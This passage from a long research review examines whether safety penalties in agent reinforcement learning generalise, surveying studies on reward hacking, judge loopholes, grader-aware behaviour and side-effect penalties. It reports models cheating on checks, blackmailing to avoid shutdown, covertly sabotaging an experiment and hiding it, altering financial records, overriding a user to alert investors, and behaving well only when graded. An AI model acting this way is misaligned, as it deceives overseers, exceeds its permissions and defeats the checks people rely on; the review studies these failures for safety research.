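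An average over all of the office agent's tasks can therefore hide the danger. The agent might rarely use public links for ordinary deliveries but use them routinely when an attachment is too large to email, because a link is then the only method that works.

Ward and colleagues also trained SmolLM2-135M, a very small model, in six toy environments. In one, the model answered questions such as what colour a banana is, and earned a little extra reward for each of four emphatic words. The check flagged all of them except "indeed". The model often used both "indeed" and "actually" when there was no penalty, but consistently used "indeed" when flagged words were penalised. Across the six environments, penalised models kept cheating, almost entirely in ways the checks did not flag.

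Ward and colleagues deliberately chose environments and checks for which penalties fail. Their results show that a partial check can turn a rare cheat into a common one, but not how often that happens in practice.

### Which gap a model exploits first

A reward can have many gaps, and a model may learn to exploit only one or two of them during training. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tried to predict which ones would be exploited in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems with a judge's verdict as the only reward. Such judges sometimes accept answers with no content, such as a lone bracket or the words "Thought process:". A rule-based checker, hidden from the model, recorded whether each answer was correct.

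For each of 14 kinds of empty answer, Lyu and colleagues measured how often the model already produced it and how often the judge accepted it. Multiplying these by the number of responses in a training step, 256, gives the gap's exposure, the expected number of times per step that training will reward it:

exposure = 256 × rate of production × rate of acceptance

Suppose the judge accepts one empty answer 90% of the time and the model writes it in 1% of responses, while the judge accepts a second empty answer 60% of the time and the model writes it in 4%. Their exposures are 2.3 and 6.1, so the model should exploit the second answer first, even though the judge rejects it more often.

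Only 19 of the untrained model's 174,760 responses were any of the 14 kinds of empty answer, so Lyu and colleagues raised the rates by first fine-tuning the model on examples that included them. Exploitation took hold in 12 of the 36 main runs. The gap with the highest exposure took hold first in all 12, the one the judge accepted most often in 6, and the one the model produced most often in 2. No gap with an exposure below 1.92 took hold within 300 steps, and neither did any gap in the control runs without the added examples.

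In four more runs, Lyu and colleagues repeated earlier runs with the same starting model, judge and random seed, but closed one gap by adding a fixed rule that rejected one kind of empty answer. In two runs, the rule blocked the kind that the judge accepted most readily, and the model exploited the same gap as before. In the other two, the rule blocked the kind the model had originally used. The model switched to a different kind, and exploitation began only 10 steps later in one run and 20 in the other. Because the original runs serve as matched controls, these two runs are good evidence that a new check can make a model change how it exploits the judge, and that closing a single gap may delay exploitation only briefly.

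Difficulty mattered here too. Lyu and colleagues compared 12 pairs of runs that differed only in whether the problems were hard or easy. In seven pairs, the model exploited a gap on the hard problems alone, and in no pair did it do so on the easy ones. GRPO helps to explain this. If the judge accepts a share *q* of the responses in a group of eight, an accepted response has an advantage of

√(7(1 − *q*) / 8*q*)

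That is about 1.9 when the judge accepts a fifth of the responses and 0.7 when it accepts about two thirds. An accepted empty answer changes the policy more on hard problems, because it is often one of the few rewarded responses in its group.

A checker written in code either recognises a route or doesn't, so it never penalises the routes it misses. The gap the agent exploits first should then depend mainly on how often it already takes each missed route and how often that route completes the task. Developers can estimate both rates before training by running the agent and examining the attempts that no check flagged.

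A low starting rate is only temporary protection. In some of Lyu and colleagues' runs, a second kind of empty answer later replaced the first, and the judge accepted the replacement more often. Their measure predicts the first gap a model exploits but not what follows.

### Harm that is left over and harm that grows

After training, the judge that supplies the reward can miss a larger share of the remaining harm without missing more harm in total. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) measured the share and the total separately. They trained two chat models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, with rewards from Jev, a commercial judge that returns the probability that a response is harmful. For harmful requests, the main reward was 1 minus that probability. Two other judges scored the responses without affecting training.

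A response counted as missed harm if one of these reference judges called it harmful while Jev was at least 93% confident that it was safe. Lee and colleagues recorded missed harm as a share of all harmful responses and as a share of all responses to harmful requests. The second share corresponds to the rate of unchecked harm per attempt. They call the result concentration if the first share rises while the second falls, which means that training is removing recognised harm faster than missed harm. They call it escape if the second share rises.

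When Jev's probability was the reward, missed harm became rarer in all 11 runs, as measured by the main reference judge, and the fall was statistically significant in seven. In the main Llama run, missed harm fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of responses to harmful requests. In most comparisons, however, it made up a larger share of the harm that remained. The result was partial generalised avoidance, although someone who saw only that share would have thought the models were shifting towards harm that Jev misses.

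Lee and colleagues then converted the same judge's output into a pass-or-fail reward, which was 1 if the probability of harm was below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. This time the harm that Jev missed rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in two Llama runs, and both increases were significant. Success rates for harmful requests on HarmBench, a standard safety test, fell from 28.7% before training to 16.3% and 16.7%, so judged by that test alone, the models would have seemed safer.

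This matters for checkers written in code, which usually return a pass or a fail. When the reward is a probability, a slightly suspicious response gets a lower reward than a plainly safe one even if the judge would pass both, so training still pushes the model away from the blind spot. A pass/fail reward would be the same for both responses. This plausibly explains the difference, though Lee and colleagues did not isolate the cause. They did find that pass/fail rewards gave the model less to learn from, since all eight rewards were identical in 92% of Llama's groups on harmful requests, compared with 70% to 75% when the rewards were probabilities.

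The evidence has several weaknesses. Lee and colleagues tried Jev's pass/fail reward on only one model. Pass/fail verdicts from another judge raised missed harm on Llama and lowered it on Qwen, but neither change was statistically significant. The researchers also measured change by comparing the first 50 steps of a run with its later steps, and they had no control run without a safety reward. The comparison between the two forms of reward is more reliable, because the judge and the training setup stayed the same.

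The size of the problem is uncertain as well. In an audit of two probability-reward runs, human annotators reviewed responses that Jev had confidently passed but the main reference judge had flagged, and they judged only 13.3% of them harmful. Lee and colleagues estimate that the reference judges overstated the amount of missed harm seven- to nine-fold. The two annotators often disagreed, so the harms Jev misses seem to be ones that people also find hard to judge.

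### No test yet with separate harm checkers

A search found no experiment that trains an agent on some harm checkers and tests it on others. Setia and colleagues did not train an agent, and Wang and colleagues evaluated their tutoring agent with the same kinds of checks they had used to train it.

Evidence about cheating applies best to harms that help an agent finish its task. Ward and colleagues' model earned a reward that it could not otherwise get by deleting a rule from the test. Similarly, an agent might share a report through a public link because the file is too big to email. These experiments contain many examples of agents switching to another route to the same goal, but hardly any evidence about whether penalising one harm leads agents to cause an unrelated one, such as overwriting last quarter's report.

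The results on systematic errors should apply to code at least as strongly as to judges, since code makes the same mistake every time. The numbers may not hold for office agents, because the models were small, with at most 14 billion parameters, and all the training runs except the grid worlds used tasks that the model completes in a single response. An agent that takes dozens of steps has more ways to cause harm, but also more chances to notice that a file is confidential or to find a safe way to send it.

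Researchers could run the missing experiment with existing tools. Hu and colleagues' coding tasks already include general rules against destroying files, leaking sensitive data and changing access without permission. Researchers could train one agent with a penalty only for destroying files and another only on task success, then compare how often each leaks data or changes access. To also detect whether an agent switches to another way of destroying files, they would need an oracle that recognises destroyed files regardless of the method used.

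## Whether avoidance extends to harms that no check covered

Until someone runs that experiment, the best evidence on whether avoidance spreads comes from other kinds of safety training. The office agent loses reward whenever it emails an outsider. It could learn at least three lessons from those penalties: to avoid that act, to avoid harm, or to avoid whatever is checked for by the grader, meaning the checker, judge or other system that sets the reward. All three make outside email rare in training, so the checker's count of those emails can't distinguish them. Their effects differ elsewhere, as shown here relative to a control run and ignoring rescaling.

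| What the agent learned to avoid | Outside email on an unfamiliar task | Public link in an obvious test | Public link in ordinary work |
|---|---|---|---|
| The act | May return | About as common | About as common |
| Harm | Rare | Rarer | Rarer |
| What the grader looks for | Rare if the agent expects the check | Rarer if the agent expects a grader to object | About as common |

An agent may learn to avoid harm, or only to avoid what the grader checks. It can also learn a mixture of the two, or learn one for programming and the other for email. Both can produce the same result in a test that is obviously a test, so a good safety score may mean only that the agent has identified what the test measures.

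### Safe behaviour on unfamiliar tasks

Slutzky, Slor and colleagues give a reason to expect agents to learn the narrowest lesson. They argue that doing a task safely depends on the task in a more complex way than merely completing it does. For example, the office agent emails every report much the same way, but who may read a report depends on its contents. When an agent that has practised on a few reports gets a new one, it has more to work out about who may read it than about how to email it.

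Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, make the argument exact for a simple control problem. The state is a list of numbers, and a controller turns the current state into an action. The task is a matrix *Q* that sets the cost of each kind of deviation. Every task has a best controller if disturbances don't matter, *K*(unsafe), and a best controller against the worst disturbance, *K*(safe). The Lipschitz constant, Lip, is the most that the controller can change per unit of change in the task. When it is large, two similar tasks may need very different controllers, so known tasks are a poor guide to new ones. Under certain conditions,

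Lip(*K*(safe)) ≥ α³ / (‖*A*‖ (2 + 4‖*B*‖²‖*R*⁻¹‖)) × Lip(*K*(unsafe))

*A* describes how the state carries over from one step to the next, *B* how actions affect it, and *R* how heavily actions are penalized. Double bars mark a matrix's size, and α, which is at most 1, measures how closely the extremes of the three matrices align.

The coefficient in front of Lip(*K*(unsafe)) can be arbitrarily large, but it can also be below 1, in which case the theorem doesn't show that safety is harder to generalise. If α, ‖*B*‖ and ‖*R*⁻¹‖ all equal 1, the coefficient is 1/(6‖*A*‖). It exceeds 1 only when ‖*A*‖ is below about 0.17, but the theorem's conditions allow ‖*A*‖ up to about 0.26. In simulations of small systems, the safe controller's constant was consistently larger, even where the theorem gave no guarantee.

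Slutzky and colleagues also trained a language-model agent to keep customer records through a simulated web browser. The agent, a Llama 3.2 model with a billion parameters, learned by imitating GPT-5.2. In one version GPT-5.2 followed safety rules, such as warning the user about an invalid email address, and in the other it had none.

| Teacher | Imitation error on training tasks | Imitation error on new tasks |
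|---|---|---|
| With safety rules | 16.5 | 25.9 |
| Without safety rules | 15.8 | 16.9 |

The agent copied both teachers about equally well on familiar tasks, but on new tasks its error rose by 57% with the safe teacher and 7% with the other teacher. The gap was wider for a simulated drone, whose errors on new targets were about six to eight times as high with a safe teacher.

These errors measure how far the agent's output was from its teacher's, not how often the agent did harm. The agent also learned by imitation, so the result may not hold for reinforcement learning. And because the same safety rules applied to familiar and new tasks, the experiment tested whether the agent avoids listed harms in new situations, which is easier than avoiding harms that nobody listed.

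In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) found a similar gap between chatbots and agents. The study used ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks with simulated tools. Most of the tasks are legitimate requests that carry a risk, such as raising a patient's dose of a diabetes drug without being told the new dose. All 19 open-weight models tested scored poorly on safety because they usually acted at the first opportunity. Qwen 2.5 7B, for example, guessed the dose. Plaut suggests that the developers' safety training may not carry over to complex work with tools.

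Training on agent tasks did carry over to other agent tasks. Plaut trained four models on half of the benchmark with direct preference optimisation, which makes the better of two recorded attempts more likely. A language-model judge decided which attempts were safer. On the other half of the tasks, a different judge rated the trained models much safer. When asked about the patient again after training, Qwen requested the new dose.

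An agent that stops to ask will avoid many harms that no check covered without having learned anything about them, but it will also get less done. Across Plaut's training setups, models lost helpfulness roughly in proportion to the safety they gained, even when the training rewarded both. Some of the recorded attempts were both safe and helpful, but none of the trained models learned to be both.

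### Training on reasons as well as actions

Anthropic's Claude 4 models had the same weakness. Their safety training consisted mostly of chats without tools, and in fictional tests the models sometimes took drastic action, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of correcting this.

The first training data closely resembled the tests. Claude generated tens of thousands of scenarios that gave a model a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. A judge then removed responses in which the model took the unethical option. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of the remaining transcripts cut its average rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15% across three tests, on blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

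The filter gives much the same information as a checker, because it detects only whether the model did the forbidden thing. Kutasov and colleagues next generated responses using prompts with added instructions, such as to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to oppose deception, then removed the instructions before training. In these transcripts, the model made the same choices as before but reasoned more about its ethical obligations.

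The most efficient data looked much less like the tests. It consisted of chats in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice. The model has no tools and faces no dilemma itself.

| Training data | Approximate size in tokens | Misbehaviour on the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| No added data | – | 22% |
| Declines the harmful option | 30 million | 15% |
| Declines it with ethical reasoning | 30 million | About 3% |
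| Same method, more data | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advises a user on a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

Unrelated chats alone don't explain the result in the last row. The researchers had Claude rewrite each piece of advice to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes the character the company wants Claude to have. When they skipped this step, the rate was 19%.

The model trained on advice also did best on an older version of Anthropic's broader automated audit, which looks for many kinds of misbehaviour. Training on scenarios like the tests had not reduced misbehaviour on held-out audit measures. Training on reasons therefore produced generalised avoidance, while training close to the tests suppressed the tested harms and left others in place. Production models fit this pattern, though they differ in many other ways. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios like the tests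 and almost never blackmailed anyone in them, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training.

Most of these runs used supervised training, in which the model learns to reproduce chosen transcripts. Kutasov and colleagues report similar effects when the same prompts are used in reinforcement learning with suitable rewards, but a checker written in code wouldn't necessarily provide such a reward. Supervised training lets researchers choose the reasoning that comes before a safe act, whereas a checker rewards any reasoning that leads to a pass. The model would get the same reward for reasoning that "this report is confidential" as for reasoning that "the checker would notice."

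In one reinforcement learning experiment directly relevant to agents, the researchers added tool descriptions to chats containing harmful requests and made the system prompts more varied and complex. The tools were never useful, and the user's requests stayed the same. Including these versions in training made scores on the three tests improve slightly but noticeably faster, even though the versions added no harms to the list.

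### Rewarding broad traits

Training a model on a narrow harmful task can make it behave harmfully in other areas. In 2025, Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, and it began giving dangerous advice on unrelated subjects, as Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* recounts. Whether penalising a narrow harm also reduces other harms should depend on which traits tend to accompany the rewarded behaviour. In simulations by Soubki and colleagues, a trait that was not part of the reward became more common if it was positively correlated with the rewarded quality, and less common if the correlation was negative.

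OpenAI researchers tried to produce the beneficial version with reinforcement learning (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*). They wrote descriptions of 15 traits, including honesty, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm. A language model then generated realistic conversations that called for these traits in 12 fields, such as health, law and engineering. Each conversation came with criteria for a good response. The researchers replaced 5% of an ordinary training mix with these conversations and compared the resulting model with one trained for the same amount on the ordinary mix alone.

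The trait-trained model did better on 44 of 53 independently built tests of safety and benefit, and the average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty improvements and three declines were statistically significant. Another run, which used only health conversations for the 5%, improved scores on 17 of 19 tests outside health. One of those tests has programming tasks that a model can pass only by cheating, and the score for not cheating rose from 13.6% to 40.0%.

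To separate the effect of the trait reward from that of the conversations, Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and following instructions. This model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, whereas the model trained with the trait reward improved on seven. The conversations alone therefore do not explain the gains.

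Refusals explain part of the change. The trait-trained model refused in 23.9% of responses on the alignment tests, compared with 13.2% for the control, and in 2.7% of everyday chats, compared with 1.5%. But it still scored higher than the control on 19 of 20 tests when the comparison included only questions that neither model refused.

The gain could also come from the model learning to recognise tests and give answers that graders score highly. Sixteen of the 53 tests used data from real use, and the model improved on 14 of these, though by a smaller average of 3.6 points. The whole gain is therefore unlikely to come from tests that look artificial, but the model could still have learned to behave as though every task is graded.

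This is the strongest evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model to avoid harms its reward doesn't cover. But the reward was much broader than a typical safety check. It was based on whether a response was honest or careful, while the office agent's checker checks only the address line. The health-only run shows that broad traits can spread beyond the one field where they were trained, but it doesn't show that a narrow prohibition can become a broad trait.

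### Whether the lesson survives later training

Developers may continue to train an agent on ordinary tasks after its safety training, which could undo what it learned. Plaut tested this by training models for safety and then for helpfulness, and measured how much of the safety gain remained:

persistence = (*S*(both) − *S*(helpfulness)) / (*S*(safety) − *S*(helpfulness))

*S*(both) is the safety score after the two stages, and the other scores come from models that had only one kind of training. A value of 1 means helpfulness training did no damage, and 0 means it erased the safety gain. The average was 0.84, and individual models ranged from 0.64 to 1.05. When safety training came second, it removed nearly all of the earlier gain in helpfulness.

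Plaut could not rule out that the helpfulness training was weak. That training also used a fixed set of recordings, so the agents could not discover harmful shortcuts and earn reward from them.

Good behaviour is harder to preserve when training rewards misbehaviour. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes models that received character training, meant to instil rules or values, before reinforcement learning on programming tasks with exploitable tests. They still learned to cheat. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning exploits that its reward encourages.

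Both results can hold for the same agent. The office agent's caution may survive a lot of further training on tasks that it can finish safely, but is more likely to erode on tasks that it can finish only by using a public link, as the experiments with partial penalties also suggest.

Jagadeesh and colleagues tested persistence more directly by training models to give bad medical advice. A measure of general alignment fell by 0.08 in the trait-trained model and by 0.36 in the comparison model. But the comparison model had not been through reinforcement learning, so ordinary reinforcement learning might have given the same protection. Their tests that used prompts to make models behave badly had a better control. A prompt for a harmful medical persona cut the control's average score from 0.395 to 0.144, and the trait-trained model's from 0.455 to about 0.336.

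### Why new failures are not evidence of displacement

By mid-2026 Anthropic had largely stopped its models from blackmailing people in the original tests, but researchers were finding other failures. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) used an auditing agent to put models from several developers into simulated jobs.

In one scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro worked for a fictional research team and had objected to an experiment on another model. It secretly replaced a data file with zeros, so the experiment appeared to succeed while doing nothing. Gemini interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs and concealed it in 11. Of the other eleven models, only Kimi K2.6 interfered covertly, and it did so once. Most of the eleven sometimes stopped or altered the experiment and told the team.

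In a second scenario, a founder closing a company asks for help hiding a $35,000 payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 altered company records in all 20 runs and GPT-5.5 in 13, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did.

These results cannot show that safety training pushed misbehaviour out of blackmail and into sabotage or fraud. Lynch and colleagues were looking for failures and adjusted their scenarios until they found them. Even if training had halved every kind of misbehaviour, this search would still have found examples. Showing such a shift requires a control run, but they compared rates across different finished models, which differ in much more than safety training.

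Companies also discover existing failures that they had missed. After a series of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic reported that its audits before release had not led it to expect misbehaviour that severe. It then added tests for the problem, including a misconfigured hacking challenge with no permitted solution. A company that adds tests after each surprise will see its list of known failures grow even if its models are improving.

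The case studies show that concern about harm can also cause problems. In some runs of the fraud scenario, GPT-5.5 used the founder's laptop to warn investors after he had told it to stop. The agent disclosed private information on its own judgement and could have been wrong, even though stopping the fraud may seem admirable. A checker that tested only for helping with fraud would have passed this behaviour.

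Judges can have the same problem, which matters if their verdicts serve as the safety reward. Lynch and colleagues gave Claude models transcripts in which another Claude model had refused an instruction on ethical grounds, and asked whether it had complied. Claude Mythos Preview mislabeled 85.6% of these refusals as compliance when told that the correct label would be used to train such refusals away. When the stated consequence was reversed, the figure fell to 16.7%. A stricter definition of compliance lowered the 85.6% to 6.7%, but about three quarters of the responses contained no valid label, mostly because Mythos Preview declined to give one.

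### Learning what the grader wants

Models can also learn to behave badly mainly when they expect to be graded. Astral Codex Ten describes an August 2026 study in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the most exploitable environments they could find. The resulting model, which they called "Hacker Opus", cheated readily on graded tasks. On safety tests that didn't involve hacking, benchmarks or grading, it did no worse than the regular model. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. But it would do such things if a prompt said that it would be graded and the environment contained a clearly visible grader.

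A safety reward could train an agent to avoid harm when it sees signs of a grader and to be less careful otherwise. Ordinary tests could miss this because the agent might recognise them as tests. Researchers therefore need a way to change what the agent believes about its grader and see whether its behaviour changes.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this with invented documents. They trained one copy of a model on articles and memos implying that its grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and a second copy on documents implying the reverse. They then gave both copies a task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. Setting the grader against another authority matters because a model that reads only about the grader's preferences may assume that its users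 share them.

The researchers applied the method to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run with no safety training. The table shows how often each version broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

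Højmark and colleagues make their main comparisons using the difference in log-odds, where the log-odds of a rate *p* is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). On that scale, the effect of the belief grew from about 0.7 early in training to 4.2 late in training. Across 14 programming tests, later versions also tended to follow the grader's supposed preferences on style, such as which quotation marks to use. Their responses to conflicts between other authorities changed comparatively little. To check the method, the researchers applied it to models trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. In a test with short programs, it correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please.

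Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. In the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, the average shift towards the grader's preferences rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

The trend may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The o3 run also contained no safety training, so it shows only that reinforcement learning can make honesty depend on what a model believes about its grader. Safety penalties might strengthen or weaken that dependence.

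Whether the office agent shares public links would then depend on what it thinks the checker can see. If it overestimates the checker, it will avoid links as well as outside email, and developers may think it has learned about confidentiality. But each time it tries a link in training and keeps its reward, it may learn that links aren't checked. This kind of avoidance could fade with more training, while avoidance based on concern about the leak itself would be more likely to last.

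Adding more safety training might not help. In *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, Højmark and colleagues write that training a model of this kind for alignment may change its beliefs about graders without changing its values. They cite preliminary support from earlier work by Schoen and colleagues, whose alignment training generalised significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders.

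Low rates of cheating on public tests also don't show whether avoidance extends to unchecked harms. In a comparison by the security company Gray Swan, the rate ranged from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. A rate of 0.8% is good for users whatever the model learned, but a model that avoids cheating only where it expects detection could also achieve it.

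### What varied training favours

Kutasov and colleagues improved safety by varying the settings in which they trained, and Jagadeesh and colleagues' traits came from many fields. Both results suggest that developers should train on as wide a range of situations as they can. However, van der Weij and colleagues give a theoretical reason for caution in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which presents a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis from a toy model, in which enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate even if it starts out very rare.

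An invented example shows why. Suppose an agent can handle each kind of task through a habit specific to it or through a general strategy, which starts out a thousandth as likely as the habit. Each of 100 training updates uses one kind of task and multiplies the weights of the general strategy and that task's habit by 1.1. With only one kind of task, both grow equally, so the general strategy stays a thousandth as likely. With ten kinds, each habit gets 10 updates and grows 2.6-fold, while the general strategy gets all 100 and grows almost 13,800-fold, which makes it about five times as likely as the habit on any given task.

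The general strategy here could equally be "work out what the grader wants" or "avoid harm". Both work on many tasks, so training on varied tasks favours both over a narrow rule about email addresses. Which gains more depends on how common each was at the start of training and on the tasks where they earn different rewards. An agent that avoids harm can earn as much as one that follows the grader when a safe delivery is possible. But if the file is too large to email and a public link is the only way to deliver it, the agent that follows the grader posts the link and earns the reward, while the agent that avoids harm earns nothing.

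Accurate grading removes that advantage, but it doesn't make an agent care about harm. As Højmark and colleagues point out, a model that correctly predicts its grader earns full reward however many situations the training includes, so training can't penalise its motive. Kutasov and colleagues and Jagadeesh and colleagues still measured real improvements in behaviour from varied training, but the theory suggests that developers should consider which tasks they add. More tasks with a safe solution can broaden an agent's caution, but more tasks that it can finish only through an unchecked harm will teach it which harms go unchecked.

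## Ways to widen the safety reward, and what they cost

If agents learn which harms go unchecked, developers can add checks, penalise any change the task did not need, or have a judge score the whole attempt. They also have to keep some checks out of the reward to find out whether the agent has learned anything beyond the checks it was trained on.

### Turning missed routes into checks

Setia and colleagues suggest running a state judge once, on a wider set of tasks than the existing checks cover, instead of on every training attempt. Developers could then consider adding a check wherever the judge flags harm and no existing check does. Setia and colleagues did not test this approach.

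For the office agent, the developers might run the untrained agent 1,000 times and have the judge inspect the drive, the mailbox and the sharing settings after each attempt. In some attempts that the address checker had passed, the judge reports that anyone on the internet can open the quarterly report. A person confirms the finding, and a developer writes a check for it, preferably one that tests who can open the report rather than whether the agent used that particular sharing command. The developer then runs the new check on attempts that people have already labelled safe, to see how often it wrongly flags them.

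In Setia and colleagues' tests, the state judge took between 1.5 and 2.5 minutes per attempt. At the costs they measured, judging 1,000 attempts would cost about $36 with a cheap model or $507 with GPT-4.1. Using the judge as the reward would require judging many more attempts. In *RUBAS*, Loye, Su and colleagues (2026) trained agents on 2,353 tasks, with eight attempts at each task in each of three passes, for a total of 56,472 attempts. Judging them all would cost about $2,000 per training run with the cheap model or $28,600 with GPT-4.1, whereas a finished code check costs almost nothing to run.

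False alarms also do less damage at this stage, because they take up a reviewer's time but don't affect the reward. The state judge wrongly flagged 14 of 86 harmless attempts on OS-Harm. At that rate, a reviewer would have to check about 160 false reports for every 1,000 harmless attempts.

New checks of this kind cover missed routes and records that nobody was checking, but they cannot cover a route that never appeared in the agent's attempts. If the agent takes a route once in 1,000 attempts on average, 1,000 attempts have a 37% chance of missing it, and developers need about 3,000 attempts to cut that chance to 5%. The search also finds little when a harm leaves the state unchanged, and some harms it does find, such as an unfair performance review, are hard to express in code.

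Developers may also have to repeat the search on later versions of the agent, because blocking one route can lead the agent to another, as it did in two of Lyu and colleagues' runs.

### Penalising changes the task does not need

An older idea is to penalise side effects in general, without listing them. Researchers first developed it for agents in small simulated worlds. Overman and Bayati (2026) describe two versions in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. One is relative reachability (Krakovna and colleagues, 2019), which penalises actions that reduce the agent's ability to reach other states. Overwriting the only copy of last quarter's report would bring a penalty, because the agent could no longer reach a state in which the report exists. Renaming the file would bring almost none, because the agent could change the name back.

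Attainable utility preservation, which Turner and colleagues published in 2020, measures how an action changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals. The designer supplies a set of these auxiliary goals. For goal *i*, *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the most reward that the agent could still expect to collect after taking action *a* in state *s*, with later rewards counting for less. The comparison is with a baseline action *a*₀, such as doing nothing:

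penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σᵢ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*₀)|

The agent then trains on

*R*(*s*, *a*) − λ · penalty(*s*, *a*) / scale(*s*)

The scale can be the sum of the baseline values *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*₀), and λ sets how cautious the agent should be. The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses, so it would also apply to an agent that gave itself administrator rights.

Suppose the auxiliary goals are to open last quarter's report, edit this quarter's and send email. Each is worth 1 while the agent can still achieve it. Overwriting the old report lowers the first value from 1 to 0, so the scaled penalty is λ/3. Posting a public link leaves all three values at 1, so the penalty is zero. The link does harm by giving outsiders information, which neither the drive nor the agent's abilities reflect. The designers could add the goal of keeping the report confidential, but then they would be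 listing harms again.

A penalty on irreversible actions can even penalize the safer of the two deliveries more. The agent can't take back a proper email to the finance team, but it can close a public folder a minute later, even though anyone who copied the report still has it. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) mentions a recent guard, POLAR, that blocks tool calls whose actions are hard to reverse. An office guard built on that principle would need an exception for ordinary email, and it might not block a public link.

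Overman and Bayati name three drawbacks of attainable utility preservation. Designers have to compute the best achievable reward for every auxiliary goal, they have no principled way to choose λ, and they get no guarantee about how often harm will occur. In place of the *Q* values, Overman and Bayati's own method accepts any scores, such as ratings from smaller models. It also adjusts λ after each action:

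new λ = λ + η(ℓ − α)

Here ℓ is the observed loss, α is the violation rate the designer will tolerate, and η is the step size. With α at 5% and η at 0.1, a violation with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.095 and each safe action lowers it by 0.005, so 19 safe actions offset one violation. In tests on programming tasks and on text games that record ethical violations, violation rates came close to their targets. But the method selects actions while the agent is in use and does not train the agent. Its guarantee also covers only detected violations, since an undetected one lowers λ just as a safe action does.

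*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a check that would be easier to use as a reward, although the paper uses it only for evaluation. Each task has a list of the changes the user has authorised. Code extracts every successful change from the trajectory, removes the authorised ones and a few bookkeeping changes, and treats the rest as side effects. The office agent's list would contain only one email to the finance team, so the check would catch the link that opened the folder to the public, even if nobody had thought of public links.

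The benchmark consists of 201 harmless requests involving email, calendars and support tickets. Across 11 models, agents made an unauthorised change in 15.2% of 2,211 attempts, and in 12.8% of the attempts that met the user's goal. Many of these changes came from ambiguous requests, such as a request to forward an email when two emails fit the description. The agent is expected to ask first in these cases, so any change it makes before asking counts as unauthorised. Without the ambiguous requests, the rate for successful attempts is 4.1%.

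An agent can avoid side effects without getting less done. GPT-5.4 met the user's goal in 88.1% of attempts and DeepSeek V3.2 in 87.6%, but GPT-5.4 made unauthorised changes in only 7.5% of attempts, compared with 23.9% for DeepSeek V3.2. Because these are different models, the comparison does not show how training on the check would affect task success.

The check doesn't cover reading, so an agent that opens a salary file and repeats the figures in its answer would pass. It also records which fields changed but not what the agent wrote in them, so an authorised email could contain a password and still pass. And because it compares sets of changes, it might count two identical emails as one. This could matter in practice. *Small agents should know what their tools do* reports that Li (2026) found frontier agents repeated a write in 56–74% of episodes in which the first attempt was still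 in progress or the request had arrived twice.

The main drawback is that someone has to write an authorisation list for every training task, and a list that is too short penalises good work. For example, if the report is too large to email, the manager may be happy with a link that only the finance team can open, but the check would treat it like a public link. Wang and colleagues trained their tutoring agent with a similar private list, on tasks where they could decide in advance which changes to permit.

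### Rewards from rubrics and judges

Three projects from 2026 built broader scores into reinforcement learning for agents. Loye and colleagues rely least on a judge. For each task, GPT-5.1 writes a rubric by filling in templates, for example that the agent must not call a certain tool or pass on text that looks like a password. Code tests every criterion except whether the agent refused. The criteria fall into four groups, covering the choice of tools, the arguments passed to them, the final response and helpfulness. Each group gets a score *r*ᵢ from −1 to 1, and the reward is their weighted average:

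*R* = Σ *w*ᵢ*r*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ

The four weights are 3, 0.5, 2.5 and 0 for harmful requests, and 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 3 for harmless ones. An attempt that runs out of space scores −0.5, and one with no reasoning before its final response loses 0.6. A rubric written for the task can include harms that a general list leaves out, but its code still detects only the routes to harm that GPT-5.1 identified. People who revised a sample of the rubrics generally made them stricter.

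Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDoG 1.5*, score usefulness, *U*, with code and safety, *S*, with a small judge model:

| Situation | Reward |
|---|---|
| Ordinary task | *U* |
| Malicious request | *S* |
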